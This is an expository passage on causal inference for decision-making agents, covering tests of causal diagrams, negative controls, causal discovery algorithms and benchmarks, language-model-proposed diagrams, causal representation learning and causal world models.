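Even a widely accepted diagram rarely passes every test against real data. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) checked three widely accepted diagrams with tests that should each give a false alarm 5% of the time. The diagram of protein signals in human cells failed 8% of its tests, the diagram of a cloud computing system failed 22%, and the diagram of car fuel consumption failed 50%. Unrecorded common causes can produce such failures, and so can tests that give more false alarms than they should.

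To judge whether a failure rate is too high, Eulig and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the variable names on the diagram at random and calculate how often a shuffled diagram fails no more tests than the original. This happened about 3% of the time for the protein diagram and almost never for the other two. The car diagram was therefore much better than chance, even though it failed half its tests.

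They also simulated experts who knew the links among some of the variables and guessed the rest. On the three real datasets, diagrams from experts who knew 80% of the variables or fewer did not do significantly better than diagrams with shuffled labels, so the test can catch poor diagrams. But beating shuffled labels is a low standard for a diagram used to check a treatment policy, since a diagram could pass easily with its one crucial arrow missing.

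Analysts can test whether sequential data have the Markov property. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) tested for it in eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state for each hour included blood glucose, food and exercise, and the action was an insulin dose. If the property held, adding data from earlier hours to the current hour's data would not improve predictions of the next hour.

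One, two or three hours of history were not enough. With four hours, the evidence against independence was too weak to reject it (p = 0.068, against a threshold of 0.01). Of the ten lengths tried, four hours also produced the policy with the highest estimated value, −52.57. Eight hours came close at −54.85, while one hour gave −90.82. These values are estimates from the records of six people, and nobody was treated according to the policies.

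Sometimes no amount of history is enough, because a hidden state that persists over time links the distant past to the future along a path that avoids every recorded variable. If the data keep failing the test for the Markov property as more history is included, that is a sign of a hidden state. A pass is less informative, since the store manager's misleading records also have the Markov property.

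### Negative controls

*Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) notes that offline data cannot show that there are no unrecorded confounders. Analysts can still look for signs of them with a *negative control*, a variable for which the true causal effect is known to be zero.

According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the action must not affect a negative control outcome, and the control must share the suspected confounders with the outcome of interest. If the action and the control are still associated after the analyst adjusts for the recorded variables, something other than the action's effect must be responsible.

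For alcohol treatment, a suitable control might be whether patients kept their vaccination appointments in the year before treatment. Treatment cannot affect earlier attendance, but motivation probably does. If patients who later received medication had missed more appointments than others with the same initial condition, that would suggest physicians were responding to something that S₁ does not capture.

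The systematic review *Influenza vaccination in patients with end-stage renal disease* includes a study in which vaccinated patients had 0.71 times the odds of dying during the influenza season that unvaccinated patients had, after adjustment for recorded differences. Outside the season, when the vaccine could have had little effect, the ratio was 0.45, so the vaccinated patients were probably healthier to begin with. In another study in the review, the ratio was 0.73 in season and 0.90 outside it. The 0.90 was compatible with no difference, so the out-of-season control gives much less reason to doubt that study.

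Another test is to replace the action with one that should not affect the outcome. In *Association of Influenza Vaccination With SARS-CoV-2 Infection and Associated Hospitalization and Mortality*, older people who had received an influenza vaccine had a 22% to 24% lower risk of coronavirus infection. But those who had attended a routine health examination also had a 15% lower risk. Since an examination is unlikely to prevent infection, some of the vaccine's apparent benefit probably came from differences between the people who chose to have it and those who did not.

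Negative controls can mislead in both directions. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, point out that measurement errors can produce an association without any confounding, and that two biases can cancel out and hide confounding that is present. A small bias in the control can also accompany a large one in the outcome of interest. The assumption that the control and the outcome share their confounders is untestable. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which only 4.3% explained why this assumption was reasonable. They recommend deciding in advance which bias to look for and what would count as finding none.

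### Diagrams that fit equally well

Eulig and colleagues describe a diagram that passes their test as "corroborated (but not verified)". One reason it isn't verified is that different diagrams can imply the same independences. The chain X → W → Y, the reversed chain X ← W ← Y and the fork X ← W → Y all imply only that X and Y are independent given W. Testing for independences therefore couldn't distinguish them even with unlimited data, and neither could an algorithm that learns diagrams from independences.

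The order of events often settles which way an arrow points, but it doesn't rule out a hidden common cause, such as the patients' age in the clinic example, which made the worse treatment look better.

*Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs* recommends drawing every diagram that remains plausible and checking whether the same adjustment gives an unbiased estimate under all of them. If it does, the disagreement between diagrams does not affect the answer. If it doesn't, the analyst should report each interpretation.

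In the alcohol example, the crucial disagreement is whether patients' motivation influenced the physicians' choice of treatment. If it did not, the recorded variables are enough to estimate the effects of the treatments. Otherwise they are not enough, and the clinic has a good reason to start measuring motivation before treatment.

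## Learning the diagram from data and experiments

Sometimes the variables are known but nobody knows how to draw the arrows between them. For example, an engineer may have every sensor reading from a factory but little idea which of the measured quantities affect which others. *Causal discovery* algorithms try to infer the arrows from records, experiments or both.

The number of possible diagrams grows very quickly with the number of variables. Any two variables can have no arrow between them or an arrow in either direction, so three variables, which make three pairs, give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Two of those are loops, leaving 25 diagrams. Five variables allow 29,281 diagrams, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. A computer checking a million diagrams a second would need about 130,000 years to check all the ten-variable diagrams, even ignoring hidden common causes.

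### Three diagrams with identical records

Suppose a factory has three pumps, X, W and Y, and each runs half the time. W matches X (both on or both off) 90% of the time. Y matches W 80% of the time, whether X is on or off.

In the chain X → W → Y, the probability that all three pumps are on is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. The reversed chain X ← W ← Y starts from Y and gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, which is also 0.36. The fork X ← W → Y starts from W and gives 0.36 again. The other seven combinations of on and off match too, because the rules of probability allow the same frequencies to be written in three ways:

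P(x) P(w | x) P(y | w) = P(y) P(w | y) P(x | w) = P(w) P(x | w) P(y | w)

The three diagrams therefore match in every recorded frequency as well as in the independences they imply, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. The records do rule out the collider X → W ← Y. That diagram would make X and Y independent, but they are in the same state 74% of the time.

An experiment can separate the three. If an engineer forces W on, only the pumps that W influences will respond:

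| Diagram | How often X is then on | How often Y is then on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X → W → Y | 50% | 80% |
| X ← W ← Y | 90% | 50% |
| X ← W → Y | 90% | 80% |

A policy that switches W on to keep Y running would work under the first and third diagrams but do nothing under the second.

### How the algorithms search

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses independence tests. It has four steps:

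1. Join every pair of variables with a plain line.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, either on their own or given some of their neighbours. Keep a note of which neighbours made them independent.
3. Look for two unjoined variables that both have a line to a third. If the third is not in the note for that pair, it must be a collider, so point both lines at it.
4. Give any remaining line a direction if the opposite direction would create a loop or a new collider.

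For the pumps, PC removes the line between X and Y because they are independent given W. PC recorded W as the variable that separates them, so W is not a collider, and PC leaves X – W – Y without arrowheads. This is correct because three diagrams fit the records.

Other algorithms give each candidate diagram a score. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes complexity:

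score = log-likelihood − ½ k log n

Here k is the number of probabilities or coefficients the diagram needs and n is the number of records. Greedy equivalence search (GES) repeatedly adds the arrow that most improves the score until no addition improves it, then removes arrows in the same way. The three pump diagrams fit the data equally well and each needs five probabilities, so they get the same score.

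Stronger assumptions can break such ties. The LiNGAM algorithm assumes that effects are linear, that there are no hidden common causes, and that the random disturbances do not follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. If A causes B and the algorithm predicts B from A, the leftover part of B is independent of A. If it predicts A from B instead, the leftover part of A generally depends on B. When the disturbances are normally distributed, this difference disappears and the algorithm cannot find the direction.

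NOTEARS, published in 2018, replaces the search through separate diagrams with continuous optimization. It gives each possible arrow from variable i to variable j a strength bᵢⱼ, and collects the strengths in a table B. It then minimizes

average squared prediction error + λ Σ |bᵢⱼ|, subject to trace(exp(B∘B)) − d = 0

The term with λ pushes weak arrows towards zero. In the constraint, d is the number of variables and B∘B contains the squared strengths. The matrix exponential adds up the powers of B∘B, and the diagonal of the k-th power measures the strength of all loops with k arrows, so the expression is zero only when there are no loops. Because the expression changes smoothly with the strengths, an ordinary optimizer can adjust all the arrows at once.

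*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) traced much of NOTEARS's strong performance on simulated data to the units of measurement. Suppose A has variance 1 and B equals A plus independent noise of variance 1, so B has variance 2. The total unexplained variance is 2 with the arrow A → B (1 for A plus 1 for B) and 2.5 with the arrow reversed (2 for B plus 0.5 for A). NOTEARS selects the direction with the smaller total, which is the correct one here.

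If we record A in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance becomes 100 and the two totals become 101 and 52, so the same method reverses the arrow.

In typical simulations, variables accumulate variance from their causes. Reisach and colleagues measured how often variance rises from the start of a directed path to its end, and found an average above 0.94, where 0.5 would be uninformative. A simple baseline that sorted variables by variance and predicted each from the earlier ones did about as well as NOTEARS. NOTEARS did far worse after they rescaled all variables to the same variance. In real data on protein signals in cells, the measure was only 0.57. Anyone using a method like NOTEARS should at least rerun it with the variables in different units.

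### Tests where the diagram is known

Researchers often evaluate a learned diagram by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of proposed arrows that are correct) and recall (the share of true arrows that the algorithm found). A perfect diagram has an F1 of 1. If half the proposed arrows are wrong and half the true ones are missing, F1 is 0.5.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compared 18 methods on 1,200 artificial causal models. A thousand of these were randomly generated, 100 described everyday processes such as a household's exposure to wildfire smoke, and 100 were built around scientific formulas. The methods received 1,000 rows of observational data from each model. Some of the average F1 scores were:

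| Method | Approach | Random models | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Orders the variables at random, then uses regression | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| NOTEARS | Continuous optimization | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| PC | Independence tests | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GIES | A version of GES that can also use experiments | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| TabCausal | A neural network trained on many causal models | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
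| FoundCause | A neural network trained on many causal models | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

NOTEARS did no better than the random control, and PC did only slightly better. FoundCause, which was pretrained on synthetic models with known arrows, did best. But Li and colleagues warn that pretrained methods may score well partly because the test models resemble their training models. On 13 real datasets with published diagrams, FoundCause's average F1 was only 0.21, and the best method, CDFM, reached 0.39. Some of those published diagrams may be wrong, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

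On models with 30 variables, FoundCause's F1 rose from 0.43 with 100 rows of data to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000.

Testing algorithms on physical devices avoids the doubts about published diagrams. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes a small wind tunnel and a light tunnel in which a computer controls fans, lamps and filters. The physics is well understood, and randomized experiments confirmed the arrows in the causal diagrams. GES found the strong, roughly linear effects of the main lamp on the light sensors. It was less successful with the nonlinear effects of rotating the polarizing filters and the weak effects of some small lamps. PCMCI+, an algorithm for data recorded over time, did about as well as random guessing on the wind tunnel, although the data were of the kind it was designed for.

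The arrows between river stations are also known, because water flows downstream. In *CausalRivers*, Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2025) collected five years of flow measurements, taken every 15 minutes, from 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. They tested algorithms on small groups of connected stations and scored them by AUROC, the chance that an algorithm ranks a true arrow above a false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

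For groups of three stations in eastern Germany, the best method predicted each station's flow from recent flow at the others, and scored 0.82. PCMCI, an older relative of PCMCI+, scored 0.65, and Dynotears, a version of NOTEARS for data over time, scored 0.50. A simple rule based on one fact about rivers, which pointed every arrow towards the station with more water, scored 0.79, almost as high as the best method. The algorithms' scores are somewhat inflated, because Stein and colleagues reported each method at its best settings, which nobody could have picked without knowing the answer.

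### Why real records are harder

If an unrecorded factor influences both X and Y, conditioning on recorded variables won't make them independent, so PC keeps the line between them and may turn it into an arrow. A variant called FCI can mark pairs that may share a hidden cause, but it usually leaves more arrows undecided than PC does.

Stein and colleagues tested this problem by finding places where a river splits and deleting the station above the split. They found only 24 such groups of three stations. On these groups, the best method's score fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the score of the rule based on river size fell from 0.79 to 0.62.

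PC can delete a real arrow when two effects nearly cancel. For example, a drug might raise blood pressure directly but also calm the patient, which lowers blood pressure by almost as much. If the remaining correlation between drug and blood pressure is 0.02, a standard test needs about 20,000 records to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 1,000 records, PC would usually delete the arrow from the drug to blood pressure.

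The assumption that effects do not cancel exactly is called *faithfulness*. Reisach and colleagues note that it is untestable, but that exact cancellation is unlikely when the arrows' strengths are unrelated. This is a reasonable defence of the assumption in simulations, but a weaker one when somebody is choosing actions to cancel a disturbance.

**Feedback.** Data from a skilled behaviour policy may hide the effects that make its actions useful. In one version of Gamella and colleagues' wind tunnel, a computer keeps adjusting the fans to hold the air pressure constant. If a controller like this offsets 90% of every disturbance, only a tenth of the disturbance's effect on pressure appears in the data. Similarly, when a physician adjusts a drug to keep a patient's blood pressure steady, the records understate the effects of whatever disturbs it.

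Splitting variables by time removes loops from the diagram, but only if the measurements are frequent enough. When a pump and a pressure valve react to each other within seconds, hourly records miss the intermediate steps.

Many algorithms for time-series data assume that a cause always takes the same time to act. This assumption fails for rivers, because water travels faster when a river is high. On a group of 42 stations, PCMCI scored 0.60 with the full five years of data and 0.69 with a single dry month, while Dynotears scored 0.79 with the full data and 0.60 with the dry month. Choosing the right period can therefore matter more than having more data, but the right period depends on the algorithm.

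*SpaceTime* (2025) presents a method that instead looks for the dates when relationships change and groups periods with similar relationships. Applied to 307 river catchments, it found the expected arrow from rainfall to later river flow, though the arrow's strength varied by place. Such a method can only describe changes that have already happened, so it cannot anticipate one that begins when a new policy takes over.

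### How many experiments it takes

Experiments can determine arrow directions that the records can't, but working out the whole diagram may take many experiments. The hardest case is a diagram with a direct arrow between every pair of variables. It has no independences to find, so with ten variables the records may fit all 3,628,800 possible orderings.

Suppose there are ten variables and each experiment randomizes one. In the worst case, the first variable randomized comes last in the causal order, so nothing responds to it and the order of the other nine remains unknown. Each later experiment can likewise randomize the last of the remaining variables, so finding the full order can take nine experiments. In general, N variables can require N − 1 experiments.

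Randomizing several variables at once takes fewer experiments than randomizing them one at a time. If two variables are directly connected, an experiment reveals the direction when it randomizes one and leaves the other alone. With ten variables, an experimenter can give each a different four-digit binary number. The first experiment randomizes every variable whose first digit is 1, the second randomizes every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so four experiments are enough.

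Both counts assume no hidden common causes. If there could be such causes and changing A does not change B, then B might cause A or something unrecorded might influence both, and only another experiment can distinguish the two. The counts also assume enough data from each experiment. In Li and colleagues' tests, the F1 score of IGSP, an algorithm that compares data from different experiments, fell from 0.40 to 0.13 when each experiment changed several variables at once. They think the score fell because IGSP had too few records per experiment.

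Experimental data helped modestly overall. Replacing 200 of the 1,000 observational rows with experimental ones raised GIES's score from 0.47 to 0.52 on the models with scientific formulas and left it at 0.48 on the random models.

### Agents that test their own models

A reinforcement learning agent can choose only its own actions, much as a hospital can randomize a treatment but not a patient's age. To test whether one feature of its environment influences another, the agent has to find a sequence of actions that changes the first without also changing the second by another route.

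Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, trained agents to correct a causal model by intervening in a simple grid world. The agent loses health at every step and regains it by eating food. It can also collect keys, which open chests containing rewards. In two of the three maps, the agent usually picks up a key before it reaches the food, so a causal model learned from its experience tends to include a false link from having a key to better health.

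To correct the model, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat without one. Acting at random rarely produces this sequence. Volodin and colleagues therefore alternated between two steps. They fitted a causal model that predicted each feature from the features one step earlier, and then trained the agent on a new reward for producing data that might prove the model wrong. They compared three rewards:

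- *Loss* rewarded the agent in proportion to the model's prediction errors.
- *Edge* picked one arrow, such as the one from keys to health, and rewarded the agent for making the supposed cause high while the supposed effect was low.
- *Node* picked one feature and rewarded the agent for bringing it to a chosen value while otherwise behaving much as before.

On a small fixed map, agents that acted at random or pursued the game's ordinary reward almost never produced the correct model of health. Over ten runs, all three new rewards produced it more often, and Loss did best. Edge and Node worked quickly once they had picked the right arrow or feature, but they often picked the wrong one. On the map where objects appeared in random places, acting at random was enough to produce the correct model, because keys and food were no longer correlated.

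The result is useful because it lets an agent check its own model by acting. But the grid world is tiny, and Volodin and colleagues designed the features by hand, including combinations such as "food is here and the agent has a key". Rewarding prediction errors could also lead an agent to seek out random events. Outside a game, the most informative experiment may be harmful. For example, withholding a drug to test an arrow in the diagram puts a patient at risk.

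### Diagrams proposed by language models

Large language models can also suggest arrows for the diagram. According to *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026), they do much better than chance at identifying which of two variables causes the other, drawing on the published knowledge they have absorbed rather than analyzing data.

Some of the most impressive scores reflect language models' memory of the test diagrams. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4 the name and variables of a well-known diagram, but none of its arrows. For Asia, a small diagram about lung disease that researchers have used since the 1980s, GPT-4 reproduced every arrow. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that the newer gpt-5-nano could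 also reproduce Asia almost perfectly from memory, but had memorized little or nothing of four other diagrams.

To get around this, Srivastava and colleagues collected diagrams that experts had published after the models' training data ended. One had 11 variables related to Alzheimer's disease. On the same memory test, the F1 for this diagram was 0. When a language model went through the variables one at a time, identifying what each one affects, its F1 was about 0.55, compared with 0.93 for Asia. The model could not have been reciting the diagram, but it may have been recalling published facts about individual pairs of variables, such as age and brain volume.

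Combining the two kinds of evidence worked better. PC alone scored at most 0.51 on the Alzheimer's diagram. When Srivastava and colleagues prevented it from deleting any line that the language model had proposed, it scored 0.66 or 0.73, depending on the independence test. However, they generated the data from the experts' diagram, which makes it easier for PC to help than it would be with data from real patients.

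In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried a more elaborate combination. They asked GPT-4o about each possible arrow ten times and had it check the majority answer. They kept every arrow that both GPT-4o and GES proposed, and settled disagreements with a score based on the data and on how consistent GPT-4o's answers had been. Across five diagrams, the combination's F1 ranged from 0.68 to 0.98, compared with 0.26 to 0.72 for GPT-4o alone with descriptions of the variables, and 0.34 to 0.79 for GES alone.

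When Batool and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the dataset's name and the paper's title, it could name few or none of the variables in these five diagrams, so it had probably not memorized the diagrams. But it relied heavily on what the variables meant. Without descriptions of the variables, the combined method's F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.65 on one diagram, also about Alzheimer's disease. On a diagram about walking, where each variable combined several measurements, GES did better alone than with the language model's help.

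*DMCD* (2026) presented another combined method and likewise found no evidence that its results came from memorized diagrams. The method reached an F1 of 0.79 on a set of environmental measurements and up to 0.88 on data from computer systems.

Language models seem to be much worse at choosing a diagram from statistical evidence alone. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) argues that a separate procedure should make the final choice. In its tests, which used up to 24 variables, this approach beat models specially trained for the task by an average of 24%.

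Much of this evidence comes from GPT-4, GPT-4o and other models much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so current models may do considerably better. But even models that reason better would lack facts that nobody has published, such as whether the physicians at a particular clinic considered patients' motivation when choosing treatments.

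## Finding the variables when the agent sees pixels or text

In the examples so far, the variables were given, such as a treatment and a recovery, or three pumps. A program that plays an Atari game from the screen receives 33,600 pixels per frame. No single pixel is a sensible variable for a causal diagram, because the same pixel may show the ball in one frame and the background in the next. An agent that answers customers' messages has the same problem with words.

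Even when a system supplies variables, there may be too many. The interface to the strategy game StarCraft II provides hundreds. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) found causal discovery intractable with that many variables and picked six by hand, including the number of workers and the amount of money.

### Why the choice of variables matters

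Of the two main forms of cholesterol in blood, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL is believed to lower it. In an example from *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025), each is either 0 or 1. The probability of heart disease is 0.9 when LDL is 1 and HDL is 0, and 0.1 when LDL is 0 and HDL is 1.

Suppose an analyst records only total cholesterol, TC = LDL + HDL. A TC of 1 can come from LDL, with a 0.9 probability of disease, or from HDL, with a 0.1 probability, so do(TC = 1) has no definite effect. If a diet achieves TC = 1 through LDL in 70% of patients and through HDL in the rest, the probability of disease is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If the LDL share is 20% instead, the probability is 0.26.

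This happened in research on diet and heart disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes experiments that assigned patients to diets to raise or lower their total cholesterol. Some found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. The results conflicted even though the experiments assigned the diets, because different diets changed different kinds of cholesterol.

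*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that the model is invalid whether the arrow runs from total cholesterol to heart disease or the other way, so there may be no adequate diagram with only those two variables. Merging variables is harmless only if every way of reaching the merged value has the same effect on the outcome.

Merging variables can also create a hidden confounder. For example, if physicians saw both LDL and HDL before prescribing a drug but the learner receives only the total, the balance between the two can be a hidden confounder.

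### Recovering hidden variables from images

In *causal representation learning*, researchers try to find the variables automatically. They assume that a few hidden factors, such as the positions of objects, influence one another and together produce the images. They then try to recover the factors and the causal arrows between them.

Images alone are not enough to identify the variables. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that separating hidden factors without labels requires assumptions about both the learning method and the data. In a longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they trained more than 14,000 models on eight datasets and found no apparent way to pick out the good ones without labels.

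For example, suppose a ball rolls on a table, and its left-right position x and front-back position y are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. The diagonal positions u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2 are then also independent and normal, with the same spread. A program can describe every image equally well with either pair, but do(x = 1) and do(u = 1) move the ball in different directions.

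An intervention distinguishes between the two pairs of axes. If someone pushes the ball 1 cm to the right, x changes by 1 and y does not change, while u and v both change by about 0.71. A learner that knows the push affected only one factor can rule out the diagonal axes.

*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) builds a method on this idea. The training data are image sequences, with labels showing which factors someone intervened on at each step but not their new values. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers and assigns each number either to one factor or to a leftover group. It then predicts the next image's numbers from the current ones, and the only intervention label it can use for a factor's numbers is that factor's own. A number that mixed the ball's position with a lamp's colour would depend on two labels, so the network would predict it badly.

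The method's guarantee has several conditions:

- Each image must contain enough information to work out every factor.
- Causes must take one time step to act. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that CITRIS fails to find the right diagram when effects are faster than that. A successor, iCITRIS, allows fast effects but requires interventions that completely cut off a variable's usual causes.
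- The interventions must distinguish the factors. If two factors only ever change together under intervention, or nobody intervenes on either, CITRIS may be unable to separate them.

Even when these conditions hold, CITRIS recovers only the part of a factor that the interventions affect. Suppose a ball is in one of two boxes, and the only intervention moves it to the same spot in the other box. CITRIS can then learn "which box" as a causal variable, but it assigns the ball's position within the box to the leftover group. This may be acceptable for an agent whose own actions are the interventions, because the method finds what the agent can control.

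On computer-generated scenes with seven factors, including an object's position, rotation and shape, the best version of CITRIS recovered the factors with an average R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Two earlier methods scored 0.61 and 0.80.

Many other methods leave the order and scale of the factors undetermined. For example, a method might return a "factor 3" that equals minus twice a lamp's brightness. This is enough to work out which factors influence which, but predicting the effect of setting the brightness to 80 requires some labelled examples to convert the units.

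### A test with real light

*CausalVerse* (2025) points out that these methods are hard to evaluate on real images because researchers rarely know the true factors behind the images. Gamella, Bing and Runge avoided this problem in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) by using a light tunnel like the one in *The Causal Chambers*. A computer sets five inputs: the brightness of red, green and blue lights and the angles of two polarizing filters. The methods had to recover these inputs from photographs and sensor readings.

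An ordinary neural network trained with the correct answers could do this from the photographs alone, so the information was there. None of the three causal methods did it consistently:

| Method | Information it uses | Result on real data | Result on simulated data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive | Separate datasets with an intervention on each factor | Correlation with the true factors of 0.29 | Correlation of 0.89 |
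| Multiview | Several kinds of measurement of the same scene | Recovered the colours but not the filter angles | About the same |
| CITRIS | Image sequences with intervention labels | R² of 0.09 | R² of 0.12 |

The contrastive method's drop suggests that it cannot handle the noise of a real camera. The other two failures are harder to explain. The multiview method even had sensor readings almost identical to the angles it was supposed to recover.

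Gamella and colleagues could not rule out that a different network design or more data would have helped. They also left out a step in which the original CITRIS experiments used the true factors to choose among trained models. Omitting it was reasonable because nobody would have the true factors in practice, but it may explain some of the gap. Still, methods that fail on five inputs and a fixed camera are unlikely to find the right variables in traffic footage or medical scans.

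### World models with arrows

When people already know the variables, an agent can learn a *causal world model*, which represents how each variable's next value depends on the current values. Learning this model is easier than causal discovery in general, because time order determines the direction of every arrow in the causal graph.

*Causal dynamics learning* tests each possible arrow separately. It draws an arrow from one variable to another if the first variable's current value still helps to predict the second's next value once all the other current values and the action are known. For their six StarCraft variables and one action, Yu and colleagues needed only 7 × 6 = 42 tests. The tests assume that variables do not influence each other within a single step.

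In *DSAP*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replace the tests with continuous optimization, much as NOTEARS does, and prove that the diagram is uniquely identifiable. But their proof assumes that the state variables are always observed, so it does not apply to an agent that sees only pixels.

Yu and colleagues use one model both to simulate experience for training an agent and to explain the agent's decisions. To explain an action, the method works out which variables' current values matter most for each variable's next value under that action, then follows those links forward until they reach a reward. In a StarCraft task, the agent earned a reward for each marine (a soldier) it produced within 15 minutes. The explanation for building supply depots was that barracks require depots and produce marines, and that more depots allow more marines.

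In a small environment designed to contain misleading correlations, the method correctly identified 99.3% of the dependencies, compared with 90.0% for the same network without a causal diagram. The diagram made the agents easier to explain, but their rewards in four other tasks were very close to those of agents trained with ordinary dense models, in which every input can affect every output.

The StarCraft diagram had no arrow from the number of workers to money, although human players know that more workers collect more. Yu and colleagues attribute the missing arrow to the agent's data, because the agent had explored too little of what happens when it builds more workers. Using one model for both purposes makes the explanations more faithful to what the agent learned, but they also repeat its mistakes, and noticing the missing arrow took knowledge of the game.

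### Extracting the rules of Atari games

Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, describe a tool called COMET that recovers a game's rules as short formulas. It works as follows:

1. Record a game, including the screen, the player's actions and the contents of the simulated console's memory.
2. Detect the objects on the screen and their properties, such as the ball's height.
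3. Search for a simple formula that links each property to a memory cell, for example "height = cell A − 14".
4. Search for a formula that updates that cell, for example "A becomes A + B" whenever the ball moves.
5. Repeat the fourth step for cell B and any other new cells, until every relevant cell has an update rule.
6. Ask a language model what each cell means. In this example, GPT-4o correctly identified B as the ball's vertical speed.

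For Pong and Freeway, the cells that COMET linked to objects matched published descriptions of the games' memory. Dillies and colleagues checked other variables by changing them directly. For example, setting the ball's horizontal speed to zero should make it move straight up or down.

But in Pong, COMET wrongly inferred that the ball's speed directly sets the speed of the opponent's paddle. The paddle is programmed to follow the ball, so the two usually move at the same vertical speed, and COMET chose this formula because it is simpler than the real rule. The same correlation misleads trained policies, which use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. A method that learns from recorded play can therefore make the same mistake it is supposed to detect in policies.

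In Freeway, COMET's rule for the cars' movement included a memory cell that stays at −1 throughout play. The rule's predictions were correct, but changing the cell did not affect the cars' speed. Dillies and colleagues found such errors by hand and plan to build interventions into the tool. They did not report training an agent on the extracted rules.

COMET needs the game's memory, which has no equivalent in a hospital or on a road. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes an unrelated system, also called COMET, that plans with learned representations of the objects in an image. This is closer to the problem of finding variables from pixels, but the representations are not readable rules.

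### Does the structure make agents safer?

In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) tested causal world models on simulated systems whose true workings were known. Five systems had 10 variables and two had 20, with random causal links between the variables. The models learned from 10,000 steps of data, and in about half of those steps a randomly chosen variable was set to a random value.

A planner then chose among six actions by simulating each one three steps ahead. It rejected any action that the model predicted would push a "safety" variable over its limit, and did nothing if it rejected all six. The safety variable always had many causes, so the model had to predict indirect effects.

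The table shows the rate of unsafe choices, scaled so that a planner that knows the true system scores 0 and one that assumes actions have no effect scores 1. In training, each action set only one variable, so actions that set two were new to every model.

| World model | 10 variables, action sets one | 10 variables, action sets two | 20 variables, action sets one | 20 variables, action sets two |
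| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal, with the true diagram supplied | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Causal, with a learned diagram | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Causal, but with no penalty on extra arrows | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Best model without causal structure | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal, with learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With the observed variables, the causal model found the exact diagram in all 15 runs on the 10-variable systems. In all 396 comparisons, its three-step predictions were more accurate than those of the models without causal structure. The safety benefit was clearest for the new two-variable actions. For familiar actions on the smaller systems, the causal model was safer than its best rival in only 8 of 15 comparisons, which is no better than chance.

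The last row of the table matters most for agents that see pixels. The model in that row had the same causal design but had to learn its own variables. When an action set variable 3, the model set its own third number, but nothing in training made that number correspond to variable 3. This ambiguity in the order of learned variables, known from causal representation learning, made the planner much less safe than one with no causal structure.

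Some of the benefit came from handling actions correctly and did not require a diagram. Madapathi gave the ordinary models a simple correction that overwrites the variables an action sets and then lets the model predict the rest. For two-variable actions on the smaller systems, this improved one ordinary model from 0.40 to 0.28, about half of the way to the causal model's 0.18. (The best scores in the fourth row all include this correction.)

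The best score for one-variable actions on the smaller systems, 0.20, came from a model with learned variables and almost every possible arrow, so good planning does not always require a sparse graph. The model's training data also showed what would have happened under a different action with the same random noise, which is easy to produce in a simulator but normally unavailable elsewhere.

These systems also favoured the causal model, since each variable followed the kind of rule that the model assumes. An earlier version of the paper reported a 36-fold safety improvement over one type of neural network. Madapathi withdrew that claim after finding that the causal model had learned a diagram with no arrows, and that the test mostly measured whether models could handle action values outside the training range.

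### Agents that use language models

In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, a paper for a 2027 conference, Song and Cai tested language-model agents in systems made of separate modules, such as a shop's payment and delivery services. This division into modules already provides something close to a list of variables.

Causal Compose records what changes in other modules after each action. If a change repeatedly follows an action in the same direction and after the same delay, the method adds an arrow. Before the agent acts, Causal Compose checks whether the action's prerequisites are met and predicts its effects. If there is a problem, the agent revises the action. After the action, Causal Compose compares the result with its prediction.

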